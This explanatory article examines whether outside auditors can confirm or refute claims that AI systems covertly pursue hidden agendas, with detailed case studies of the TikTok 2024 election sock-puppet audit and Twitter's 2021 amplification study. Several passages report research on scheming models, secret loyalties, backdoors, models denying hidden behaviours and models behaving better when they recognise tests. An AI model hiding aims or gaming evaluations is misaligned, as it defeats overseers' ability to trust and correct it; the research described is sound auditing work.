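# Can outside auditors verify or refute claims that an AI system covertly pursues a hidden agenda?

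## What a hidden agenda is, and what an audit can observe

A hidden agenda in an AI system is an aim that the system's behaviour serves and that someone or something conceals from its users. Suspicion falls mostly on chatbots and on social media feeds, where software picks the posts each person sees. People have accused both of working for a political party, an owner or a government, and researchers worry that a chatbot could also come to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Because companies keep most details of how their systems work private, the people who try to check such accusations are often outside auditors: academics, journalists, regulators or specialist firms who test a system without working for its maker, sometimes with the maker's help but often without it.

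The problem is older than either product. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer reservation system that travel agents later used to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and a group inside the company began choosing ranking criteria that favoured American's own flights. They called this "screen science". Agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that favouring American's flights was the competitive reason for building the system. Few accusations end with such an admission, and most accusers have only results that look wrong, as the travel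 agents did at first.

### Four claims in one accusation

To say that an algorithm secretly works for somebody is to make four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Skew:** the system treats two sides differently, by a margin that an auditor can measure.
2. **Cause:** the system itself produces the difference, and not its users' habits or events in the world.
3. **Aim:** a person, or an objective that the model acquired in training, steers the system toward the difference.
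4. **Concealment:** users do not know about the aim, because someone or something keeps it from them.

In the SABRE case, the agents could see the skew, the display criteria explained it, and Crandall's testimony established the aim. Concealment is harder to show, since American did not deny the practice once investigators asked. The evidence for concealment is clearer in a case involving Google. Sandvig and colleagues cite 2010 tests by a researcher named Edelman, who found what appeared to be hard-coded rules that placed Google's own health service first, although the company had publicly said it would never use such rules.

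A system can also produce a harmful pattern that its designers did not intend. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders marked their videos as "responses" to popular clips on topical subjects and used pictures of their own cleavage as thumbnails, which earned them views and advertising money. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that YouTube's recommender may have ended up steering people from political news to breasts, though nobody had studied the effect. If it did, none of its designers wanted that result. In a better-documented case, Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 with the public aim of favouring posts from friends and family. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the change had the opposite of its intended effect, and divisive content gained reach.

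### The operator's agenda and the model's own objective

A hidden agenda can come from the operator (the company or person who runs the system) or from the training process. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines the first kind narrowly, as somebody intentionally causing a model to advance a specific actor's interests without users, auditors or other affected people learning of it in normal operation. The second kind is usually called scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as a system pretending to be aligned with its makers' intentions while secretly pursuing some other agenda.

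The two kinds leave auditors different evidence. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* points out that anyone who inserts an agenda has to intervene somewhere in the production process, for example by altering training data or editing the model. That intervention can leave traces in logs, data files and code history. An objective that emerges by accident leaves no such traces because nobody inserted it. However, a person who inserts an agenda can also study the auditors' methods and rework the model until it passes, whereas ordinary training involves no deliberate effort to defeat an audit.

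An AI system's behaviour alone may not show whether its developer intended that behaviour. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. A deliberate instruction could have produced much the same answers.

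### Where a tilt can enter

A feed's ranking algorithm works in stages. On X, formerly Twitter, the system first gathers some 1,700 candidate posts for each visit, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. A machine-learning model, trained on records of what people did with earlier posts, then estimates how likely this particular user is to like, reply to, repost or report each candidate. X (2026) gives the rule that turns these estimates into a ranking:

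score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. Filters remove spam, violent material and posts from muted accounts, and the system adds advertisements. Bias can enter through the training records, the weights, the filters, or manual changes to how a particular account is ranked.

A ranking system's weights alone can promote a post that starts arguments, even if nobody prefers its author's politics. When Twitter published code in 2023, a blogger named Messing reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With these invented probabilities, the first scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and the second scores 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86. The second post ranks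 higher although it is half as likely to be liked.

Even small manual interventions can matter. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, while making them 20% less likely cut it by a factor of ten. Reach also varies widely by chance, so people whose posts do badly may wrongly conclude that the platform is suppressing them.

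A chatbot's maker first trains a neural network on an enormous body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Further training rewards the answers that human raters or other models score highly. The operator then puts a system prompt, instructions that the user normally does not see, in front of every conversation. The model composes its reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different days. A bias can enter through the choice of text, the raters' preferences, the reward, the system prompt, or direct edits to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who obtains the system prompt can read a bias written there in ordinary language, but a bias from training is spread across a vast number of weights and cannot be read that way.

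### What auditors do

This sense of "audit" comes more from social science than from accounting. In the 1970s, US government economists developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies. Only the name differs, so a gap in replies is good evidence that the name caused it.

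Auditors apply this idea to platforms with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users so that the auditor can record what the platform shows them. The auditor sets up accounts that differ in one respect, such as the kind of video they watch, and compares their feeds. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal did this on TikTok. One puppet lingered on videos with tags such as "sad" and "anxiety", and after 36 minutes 93% of the videos it received were about depression. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, tried to replicate the result in Finland and found little or no personalisation. Aarne thinks this is because TikTok had probably changed its system after the Journal's report. Both findings may well have been right when they were made, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) lists such short-lived validity as a known weakness of current audits.

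Puppet accounts also behave unlike most real users, few of whom watch only sad videos. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which a language model operates the accounts, using personas that researchers draw from survey data. The researchers compare versions of the same persona that differ in one attribute, so any quirks in the simulated behaviour should largely cancel out.

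Data donated by real users avoids the artificiality. Volunteers share what their feeds contain, often through a browser extension, as a panel of US citizens did with their Facebook feeds for the news organisation The Markup. But real users also shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow and what to click. If conservatives and liberals see different things, donated data usually cannot show how much of the difference comes from those choices and how much from the algorithm.

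Randomized experiments give the best evidence of what a feed's algorithm causes. The experimenter randomly assigns real users to different feeds, for example one ranked by the algorithm and one in chronological order. Because the groups are random, a consistent difference between them that is too large to be luck comes from the feed. The extra reach that ranking gives a post or account, compared with the chronological feed, is called amplification. These experiments do not establish the aim behind an effect, because methods that rely on outputs can show that a system behaves in some way but not why, as Bekavac and Mayer observe.

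Evidence about why the system behaves as it does is mostly inside the company. Internal logs record what the system served to whom and, if the company keeps them properly, who changed which setting and when. A log entry showing that an employee raised one politician's reach would provide direct evidence about purpose, which no number of feed recordings could.

Inspecting source code may not settle the matter either, and auditors rarely get to do it. A 2025 review of 176 audit studies found only one that had examined source code. Sandvig and colleagues warned that a discriminatory algorithm will not contain an openly discriminatory line of code, and that its behaviour depends on the data it receives. Bekavac and Mayer's audit of X's public code supports this. They worked through the 2025 version, roughly 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision back from the finished timeline to its source.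 They found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection. The release also kept old code that the live system no longer used, which could easily have misled a less careful reader.

Even complete code would not show what a model has learned. Commenting on a later release of X's code, Gregor Wiedemann argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a political slant no longer needs to appear in the code, because a model trained on engagement can learn that anger holds attention. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible, and reading the code could not rule it out.

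In the remaining design, auditors inspect the model's internals. They examine the network's activity as it processes a question, look for patterns that correspond to concepts or goals, or train the model further to see whether dormant behaviour surfaces. This might reveal the reasons for a model's actions as well as the actions themselves. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that someone who observes only good actions might conclude that a model is aligned when it had merely inferred the purpose of the test.

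### Levels of access

Which of these designs an auditor can use depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also gets limited internal information, such as the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words.
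- **White-box access:** the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activity in full, and can train the model further.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor gets information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Definitions of white-box access vary slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), for instance, includes source code. How much access an audit needs is a separate and contested question.

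### How much a finding should change a belief

An auditor's finding is stronger evidence for an accusation when it is harder to explain in any other way. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of the finding if the accusation is true by its probability if the accusation is false. Multiplying someone's prior odds that the accusation is true by this ratio gives their updated odds.

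These figures are illustrative. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a covert tilt in some feed at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. An audit then finds a skew toward one party. Such a skew is 90% likely if there is a covert tilt and 60% likely if the feed simply ranks by engagement. The skew is 1.5 times as likely with a covert tilt, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the reader's estimate rises from 10% to about 14%.

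Suppose instead that somebody leaks an internal instruction to favour that party. If the tilt is real, such a leak is only 30% likely, because most such secrets stay secret. If there is no tilt, the likelihood is, say, 0.1%, to allow for a forgery or a misreading. The ratio of these probabilities is 300, so the odds become 300 to 9 and the estimate rises to about 97%.

The skew is weak evidence of a hidden agenda because ordinary engagement ranking can produce it too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted instead of by engagement reduced angry and partisan content. If one party's supporters post more of that content, engagement ranking will favour them without anyone intending it. Measuring the same skew on ten times as many accounts would not help much. An auditor would need a result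 that engagement ranking seldom produces, such as a sudden jump in one account's reach while users respond to its posts just as before.

### Why refuting is harder than verifying

A single document can prove that an agenda existed, if it is genuine and describes the system as it actually ran. It does not prove that the agenda had any effect, since an instruction may fail to work, but when a developer is accused of secret intent, the dispute is usually about the aim.

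No single test can do the same for innocence. With the same illustrative figures, an audit that finds no skew is 10% likely under a covert tilt and 40% likely without one, which lowers the reader's estimate that a tilt exists from 10% to just under 3%. This drop applies only to tilts that the test would probably have caught. If the suspected tilt affects only certain users, or operates only in the last week before an election, a clean result on other accounts or at another time is about equally likely whether or not the tilt exists, so the estimate stays near 10%.

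This problem is worse with chatbots, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. They also note that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model is not enough either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to admit to them when asked directly.

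A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models took covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. After training meant to reduce these actions, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more aware that it was being evaluated, and when the researchers removed that awareness from models' written reasoning, covert actions increased. OpenAI acknowledges that it can be impossible to tell from outside whether training has eliminated scheming or taught the model to hide it.

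Outsiders can still refute an accusation if it is specific enough. If someone claims that new accounts in one state saw fewer posts from one party during a given month, a well-designed audit in that month can show that the claim is false. An audit can't refute a claim that the platform serves a party in some unspecified way or place, because the claim's defenders can always point to an account or a week that nobody tested.

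## TikTok in the 2024 US election: an audit with automated accounts

In early 2024 the US Congress was debating whether to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Some supporters of a ban argued that the Chinese government could use the app to influence American politics. Tens of millions of young voters were also about to see presidential campaign content on TikTok, yet hardly anyone had tested whether its algorithm treated the two parties alike. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi ran such a test from April to November 2024. They released a preprint in January 2025, and Nature published the final version in May 2026.

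TikTok's main feed, For You, suits this kind of audit because it plays one recommended video after another, whereas YouTube viewers mostly pick the next video themselves. TikTok users can steer their feed only indirectly, for example by liking a video or watching it longer.

### How the audit worked

For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new TikTok accounts every week, each on its own Android phone. They faked the phones' GPS positions and internet addresses so that the accounts appeared to be in New York, which leans Democratic, Texas, which leans Republican, or Georgia, a swing state. In each state, three accounts posed as Democrats and three as Republicans. Three more accounts in Georgia had no political leaning and served as a comparison group. All the imaginary users were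 between 22 and 24 years old.

Each run lasted a week:

1. On the first day, a partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported its party, for one minute each. The unaligned accounts skipped this step.
2. For the next six days, every account scrolled passively through its For You feed. It watched ten videos for up to ten seconds each, paused for an hour and started again.
3. The researchers then reset the phone to its factory settings, so that TikTok could not connect the next account with the last one.

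The team attempted 567 runs and kept 323. TikTok suspended some accounts it had identified as bots, and other phones lost their internet connection. The Texas phones went offline for weeks in late July and August, when nobody was available to fix them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week. They counted only as many videos from each account as the shorter run contained, and dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150. They registered their analysis plan before analysing any data, which limits their freedom to pick the most striking result.

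The accounts in the final sample received more than 280,000 recommendations, covering about 176,000 different videos. The researchers could obtain English transcripts for 40,264 of these videos. They used a majority vote of three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro) to classify from each transcript whether the video was political and, if so, whether it supported or attacked one of the parties. Three political science students then labelled 500 transcripts independently. On partisan stance, the models' majority vote matched the students' in 95.7% of cases. The students also watched a sample of the videos without transcripts. Fewer of these were political, but the political ones had a similar partisan mix, so the missing transcripts probably did not distort the result much.

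### What the accounts received

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the audit, reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did with theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content aligned with the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Content counted as aligned with a party if it praised that party or attacked the other, and most of the opposing-party content consisted of attacks.

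*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, an article for a wider audience, gives the breakdown. Democratic accounts saw attacks on Democrats 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw attacks on Republicans 5.8% of the time. The difference of 8.4 percentage points is close to the 7.5% gap in opposing content as a whole, which suggests that the headline figures are percentage points too. The opposing videos shown to Democratic accounts were mostly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while those shown to Republican accounts were mostly about abortion.

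The candidates' own videos also reached the other party's accounts at different rates. In the preprint, Democratic accounts received about 27% of TikTok's recommendations of Donald Trump's videos to partisan accounts. Republican accounts received about 15% of those for Kamala Harris's videos.

Both groups of partisan accounts received more content from their own side than the unaligned accounts did. That content increased for both groups as the election approached, but more for the Republican accounts. The preprint distinguishes an algorithm that shifts all users toward one party from one that gives one party's supporters a stronger echo chamber. The findings look more like the stronger echo chamber, although the extra attacks on Democrats in Democratic feeds also have a clear partisan direction.

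The preprint's numbers differ slightly from those in the Nature version and are not always consistent with each other. Its abstract puts the same-party gap at 11.8%, while its introduction has 11.5%, an opposing-party gap of 8.0%, and 381 runs instead of 323. These differences don't change the direction of the result. The two versions also differ on who benefited, which may matter more. The Nature abstract locates the asymmetries mainly among Republican channels with a large reach, whereas one statistical model in the preprint suggested that less popular channels were more likely to reach the opposing side.

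### Could popularity explain the skew?

Engagement ranking can favour a party without anyone intending it, so the researchers built 48 counterfactual models, which are simple simulations of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed popularity alone. Each model took the videos that the accounts had seen up to a given week and drew a random sample weighted towards popular videos. For example, a model that used likes would pick a video with 30,000 likes about three times as often as one with 10,000. The researchers then compared the partisan mix of the sample with the mix that the accounts had received.

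They used 16 measures of popularity, including likes, comments, shares, plays and channel followers. Each measure had one version that ignored a video's age and two that favoured newer videos, which makes 48 versions in total (the number is 39 in the preprint's methods section). In the actual recommendations, the share of Republican-aligned videos exceeded the share of Democratic-aligned ones by about 20 percentage points. Every model predicted a much smaller gap, and most predicted a Democratic lead.

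The researchers also considered whether Democrats engage more with Republican videos than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which would give TikTok good reason to show Democrats more from the other side. They found no sign of this in the comments. People from the opposing side wrote about 13% of the comments under Democratic-aligned videos and about 10% of those under Republican-aligned videos.

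These tests make it hard to argue that TikTok recommended Republican-aligned videos because they had more likes or bigger channels. However, they do not rule out engagement in a broader sense, because the models do not include watch time. This omission is serious because Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that watching affected TikTok's recommendations more than liking or following did. The counterfactual models also apply one popularity ranking to everybody, whereas a recommender estimates what each user will do.

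Ibrahim and colleagues anticipated the objection about hidden measures and calculated how strong such a measure would have to be. It would need to favour Republican-aligned videos at least 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares together do. They consider this unlikely. But the combined score for those public measures was only 0.02 higher for Republican-aligned videos on a scale from 0 to 1, so the hidden measure would need a difference of about 0.2. If the hidden measure were watching time, this might mean that viewers typically finish 60% of Republican-aligned videos and 40% of Democratic-aligned ones. That would be a large difference, but it is possible if attacks on Democrats held people's attention especially well in 2024.

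### Were the two groups of accounts comparable?

The Democratic and Republican accounts differed in more than one respect, unlike the résumés in a hiring audit, because the researchers had to train them on real channels. They chose from 54 candidates, pairing channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, but the Democratic channels more often belonged to officeholders, such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, while the Republican ones leaned toward independent creators and commentators, such as Ben Shapiro and Tucker Carlson. TikTok may treat an account that watches hundreds of clips from members of Congress as interested in government, and one that watches commentators as interested in partisan argument. Some of the 11.5% gap could therefore reflect the style of the training videos. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance as a limitation.

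Another imbalance worked in the opposite direction. Republican accounts watched about 312 to 317 training videos on average, depending on the state, compared with 341 to 377 for Democratic accounts, because several Republican channels had published fewer than 50 videos. If less training had any effect, it should have made the Republican feeds less partisan. The researchers also adjusted for the difference, and it does not plausibly explain the skew.

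The supply of videos is a harder problem. Among the distinct videos that the models labelled, 1,949 attacked Democrats and 1,177 attacked Republicans. If creators uploaded attacks in roughly that proportion, even a feed that ignored party would have shown more attacks on Democrats. But these counts don't measure supply, because they include only videos that TikTok recommended. An auditor would need a random sample of all uploads, which sock puppets cannot provide.

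The accounts' viewing behavior may also have affected what TikTok recommended. They watched every recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever its message. A real Democrat might swipe away an attack on Harris after two seconds or watch it to the end in anger, and either reaction would influence later recommendations. The passive accounts did neither. However, KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report by a Slovak research institute that builds such bots, warns that spending more than a few seconds on a clip of 10 to 15 seconds already indicates interest. By this standard, the Democratic accounts showed interest in short attack videos. The preprint's data also show that Democratic-aligned videos were slightly longer on average, so a ten-second view covered a smaller part of them and may have counted as weaker interest.

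Because all accounts scrolled passively and behaved identically after the first day, differences between their feeds could not come from different reactions to the recommendations. This design isolates what TikTok does with a brief viewing history, but it leaves out most of what real people do. The results also apply only to an account's first week. TikTok has far more data on someone who has used it for three years, and the skew for such a person could be larger, smaller or absent.

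### Bots and real people

The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users to find out whether real users had noticed anything similar. Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to report having seen more content from their own side, and to describe the political content in their feeds as positive and pro-Trump. The researchers think this supports the experiment's findings.

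The survey's support for the experiment is fairly weak. Respondents described how their feeds had changed over the past year, whereas the experiment compared the feeds of two groups of new accounts. The respondents came from an online panel that skewed slightly Republican, and most were between 25 and 34, older than the imaginary users. Partisans may also judge the same video differently. In answers to an open question about changes to the feed in general, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned a shift toward Republican or Democratic content.

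Donated viewing records offer a better check, and European data protection law lets people request theirs from TikTok. Mosnar and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis of such records in which Savvas Zannettou and others found that users do not watch most videos to the end. Also in 2024, Karan Vombatkere and others combined donated histories with sock puppets and estimated that TikTok bases 30% to 50% of its recommendations on a user's interests. When Mosnar and colleagues later ran bots, about 36% of the videos matched the bots' assigned interests, which is within that range. So bots can reproduce some basic features of how TikTok personalises a feed. But none of these studies tested whether bots and real partisans receive the same political videos, which is the comparison needed to check the election audit.

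Newer bots are designed to behave more like people. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues gave each of their 68 accounts an interest and a point of view. A language model read each video's description and transcript while the video played. If the video matched the account's views, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it usually skipped to the next one. This is more realistic than watching every video for ten seconds, but it is still oversimplified, because real people sometimes watch videos they disagree with.

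### How long the findings last

TikTok audits are very hard to repeat, which makes them hard to check. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues set out to reproduce earlier studies of how TikTok personalises its feed, chiefly a 2022 audit by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman and the project by Vombatkere and others. These studies also relied on sock puppets, though they were not about political bias. The replication took five months and about nine person-months of work.

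Some of the difficulties came from the original researchers. One team had published incomplete code, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long the bots should watch each video. In one of the original designs, the bots watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others, a flaw that could have distorted the results.

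TikTok also changed the structure of its website several times during the replication, and each change broke the bots' software. About one video in four was now an advertisement. TikTok banned five bots before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up. When the researchers requested the bots' data from TikTok, they found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The bots had used TikTok's website instead of the app, and TikTok may have ignored those actions. The election audit avoided this problem because it ran the app on real phones and relied only on watching videos.

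Several of the older findings no longer held in 2025. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but watching videos now had a stronger effect. They had also found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, whereas the new bots received noticeably more videos on a subject when they played each one four times. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically, compared by the hashtags on their videos, were about 35% similar in the 2022 audit but only about 10% similar in the new one.

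The two rounds of data collection were between three and four years apart, so the replication cannot show when each finding stopped being true. It also cannot show how much of the change came from TikTok's algorithm, the videos available or differences in method. Mosnar and colleagues warn that even audits that start a few days apart can produce different results, because popular content changes so fast. The results also depend on how similarity is measured, as a user's country had a very large effect on the feed under a strict measure but a much smaller effect under a looser one.

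The election audit cannot be replicated exactly because the campaign is over. The researchers could not extend their own series either, because TikTok's stronger bot detection shut out their accounts after 11 November 2024. The closest later test is an audit that Pecher and colleagues ran in September 2025 and January 2026. It found a lean in the opposite direction, with accounts interested in US politics drifting toward left-leaning videos.

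The earlier finding could still be correct, because Pecher and colleagues used different bots, the website instead of the app, and a different definition of political content. They suggest that events in the United States may have caused the drift. Attacks on whichever party holds the White House (Democrats in 2024, Republicans in 2025) may attract the most attention, which would fit both audits. Neither team tested this, but a lasting covert preference for Republicans fits the later result poorly.

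### What the skew implies about intent

The Abu Dhabi researchers write that they cannot tell whether the skew towards Republicans comes from deliberate design, from the way TikTok's system responds to the videos and users around it, or from some combination. *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes three of the researchers and nobody from TikTok. One of them, Yasir Zaki, told Dolan that the study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent". Another, Talal Rahwan, said that it measured exposure, not persuasion, so it could not show that anyone's vote had changed.

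In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'* (2026) overstated the study's findings, claiming in its headline that they confirmed algorithms had "Systematically Pushed Trump to Victory". The study contains no evidence about votes and no evidence that anyone rigged anything.

In 2023 the same team published a sock-puppet audit of YouTube and found that its political recommendations in the United States skewed to the left. The researchers and their general method are therefore unlikely to find a Republican skew wherever they look. But the YouTube result also weakens the case that the TikTok skew proves a Republican agenda, because by the same reasoning YouTube must have a Democratic one. It seems more likely that recommenders often develop a political skew without anyone planning it, and that the direction depends on who posts, who watches and what holds their attention. Such patterns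 can apparently change. Early audits of YouTube found that its recommendations led viewers toward more extreme videos, while several recent ones, according to Pecher and colleagues, found that they led toward mainstream content.

The finding is therefore only weak evidence of a covert tilt, especially as the skew was largest for attack videos, which engagement ranking tends to favour anyway. The timing of the skew would be a better clue. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but came out against a ban during the 2024 campaign. If the company had decided to reward him, the skew might have jumped soon afterwards. The preprint instead describes a gradual rise in same-party content for both groups of accounts, which fits an intensifying campaign. This is only weak evidence against a deliberate decision, because the researchers fitted straight trend lines to the data, which can hide a jump.

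TikTok holds the data needed to investigate further. Its records of how long people watched each video would show whether attacks on Democrats held viewers longer, and a complete log of changes to the ranking system would show whether anyone had intervened. The company could also measure the skew among its established users, who have real habits and histories, instead of among a few hundred automated accounts posing as 22- to 24-year-olds.

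## Twitter's study of its own algorithm

Twitter had the viewing records that the TikTok researchers lacked, and in October 2021 it published a study that used them. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared what real users saw with and without the ranking algorithm. In six of seven countries, ranking boosted the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. All six authors were Twitter employees or paid consultants during the work, so this was not an outside audit. It still shows how much a company can learn about a skew with full access to its own system.

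### A control group without the algorithm

Until 2016, Twitter's home timeline showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. When the company introduced machine-learning ranking that year, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline to monitor how well the ranking worked. By 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The treatment group was a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline, like almost everyone else on Twitter.

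The researchers studied posts by national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They used public records to match 3,634 accounts with parties. They counted a post as seen by a user if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

They then calculated amplification for each day. For any set of posts, such as all those by one party's legislators, the formula is:

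amplification = (people reached in the treatment group ÷ (4 × people reached in the control group) − 1) × 100%

The 4 accounts for the treatment group being four times as large as the control group. The full formula also adds a small constant to the top and bottom so that it still works if nobody in the control group saw the posts. A result of 0% means ranking does not change reach, 100% means it doubles reach, and a negative result means it reduces reach.

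Canada had one of the largest gaps, with amplification of 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Suppose 1,000 people in the control group saw at least one Conservative post one day. Without amplification, 4,000 people in the treatment group would have seen one. With 167% amplification, 4,000 × 2.67 = 10,680 would. If the Liberals also reached 1,000 people in the control group, they would reach 5,720 in the treatment group.

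However, the formula compares each party only with its own chronological reach, so an amplification gap shows which party gained more from ranking but not which party reached more people. If the Liberals had reached 2,000 people in the control group, they would have reached 11,440 in the treatment group and stayed ahead of the Conservatives.

### Parties and individual politicians

Ranking increased the reach of every party in the comparison and more than tripled it for some. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour gained 112%. The gap between the main left-wing and right-wing parties was statistically significant everywhere except Germany, where the parties compared were the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats. Leaving out senior ministers and their opposition counterparts in Britain and Canada made little difference. Being in government did not explain the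 pattern either, since the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada.

The result changed when the researchers looked at politicians one at a time. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, they found no significant association between a politician's party and amplification. Compared with a chronological feed, the algorithm increased some politicians' reach by as much as 400% and reduced the reach of others.

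Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, however many of its politicians that person sees. To see how much this can matter, suppose two parties have two politicians each. Every politician reaches 100 people in the control group and 800 in the treatment group, an amplification of 100%.

- In the first party, both politicians reach the same 100 people in the control group but different people in the treatment group. The party's reach goes from 100 to 1,600, so its amplification is 300%.
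- In the second party, the politicians reach different people in the control group but the same 800 in the treatment group. The party's reach goes from 200 to 800, so its amplification is 0%.

Ranking may therefore have spread right-wing parties' posts to a wider set of people without favouring the typical right-wing politician. If Twitter had secretly given every right-wing politician a large bonus, the comparison of individual politicians should have revealed it. A small bonus could have been missed because amplification varied so much within each party.

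### Extremes and news

Huszár and colleagues also tested the common belief that algorithms favour political extremes. They compared far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain and Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, with mainstream parties in the same countries, and found that the more extreme parties generally gained less from the algorithm. The test covered only elected legislators, so it does not show whether ranking helped extreme posts by ordinary users.

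The analysis of news covered about 100 million posts that linked to 6.2 million articles from outlets with a large US audience. There is no agreed way to place news outlets on a political scale, so the researchers used ratings from two organisations, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, Twitter's algorithm favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones. The partisan left gained 12% and the partisan right slightly more. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left gained the least, at 10.5%, and most of the other categories differed little.

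The two organisations mostly agree about right-wing outlets but often disagree about left-wing ones. For example, AllSides rates the New York Times's news coverage as leaning left, while Ad Fontes rates it as neutral. Results also differed between outlets in the same AllSides category. Articles from Vox gained 16%, while those from BuzzFeed News lost 2%. According to the study's abstract, the algorithm "favours right-leaning news sources", but this effect is small and depends partly on who assigns the labels, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about parties.

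### What full access did not show

Only Twitter could have run this experiment in 2020, because it could assign users to a timeline at random and record every post that appeared on their screens. Outsiders could count likes and reposts but not views. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* notes that without view counts, researchers cannot tell how much of a post's engagement comes from its appeal and how much from the number of people who saw it. Outsiders later gained some of Twitter's advantages through a field experiment on X in 2023 and academics' work with Meta on Facebook.

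Even with this access, the two groups were not perfectly separate, because people in the control group saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked timeline and then shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured effects smaller than the true ones. The ranked timeline also included some posts from accounts that users did not follow, so the amplification figures combine the effects of reordering posts and adding these posts.

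The chronological feed is not a neutral standard either, because it favours people who post often, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) point out in *Auditing the audits*. If left-wing parties posted more often in 2020, their chronological reach would already have been high, leaving the algorithm less room to increase it. Amplification also has a mathematical limit, because posts cannot reach more than 100% of users. If 40% of the control group already sees a party's posts, the algorithm can amplify them by at most 150%.

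The experiment could not detect bias in content moderation, because when Twitter removed a post or put it behind a warning, it did so for both groups. If the company had removed conservative posts unfairly, both groups would have missed them and the amplification figures would have stayed the same. The study therefore weakens the claim that the ranking algorithm suppressed the right, but it can't show whether Twitter's moderators did.

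Twitter said in its announcement that the study identified the skew but not its cause. The company called for further analysis and distinguished preferential treatment built into the algorithm from the effects of how people interact with it. A randomized comparison of two whole timelines cannot separate these two causes, because the ranked timeline reflects both. To do that, Twitter would have had to vary parts of the algorithm, for example by ignoring predicted replies for a random group of users and checking whether the gap between parties shrank.

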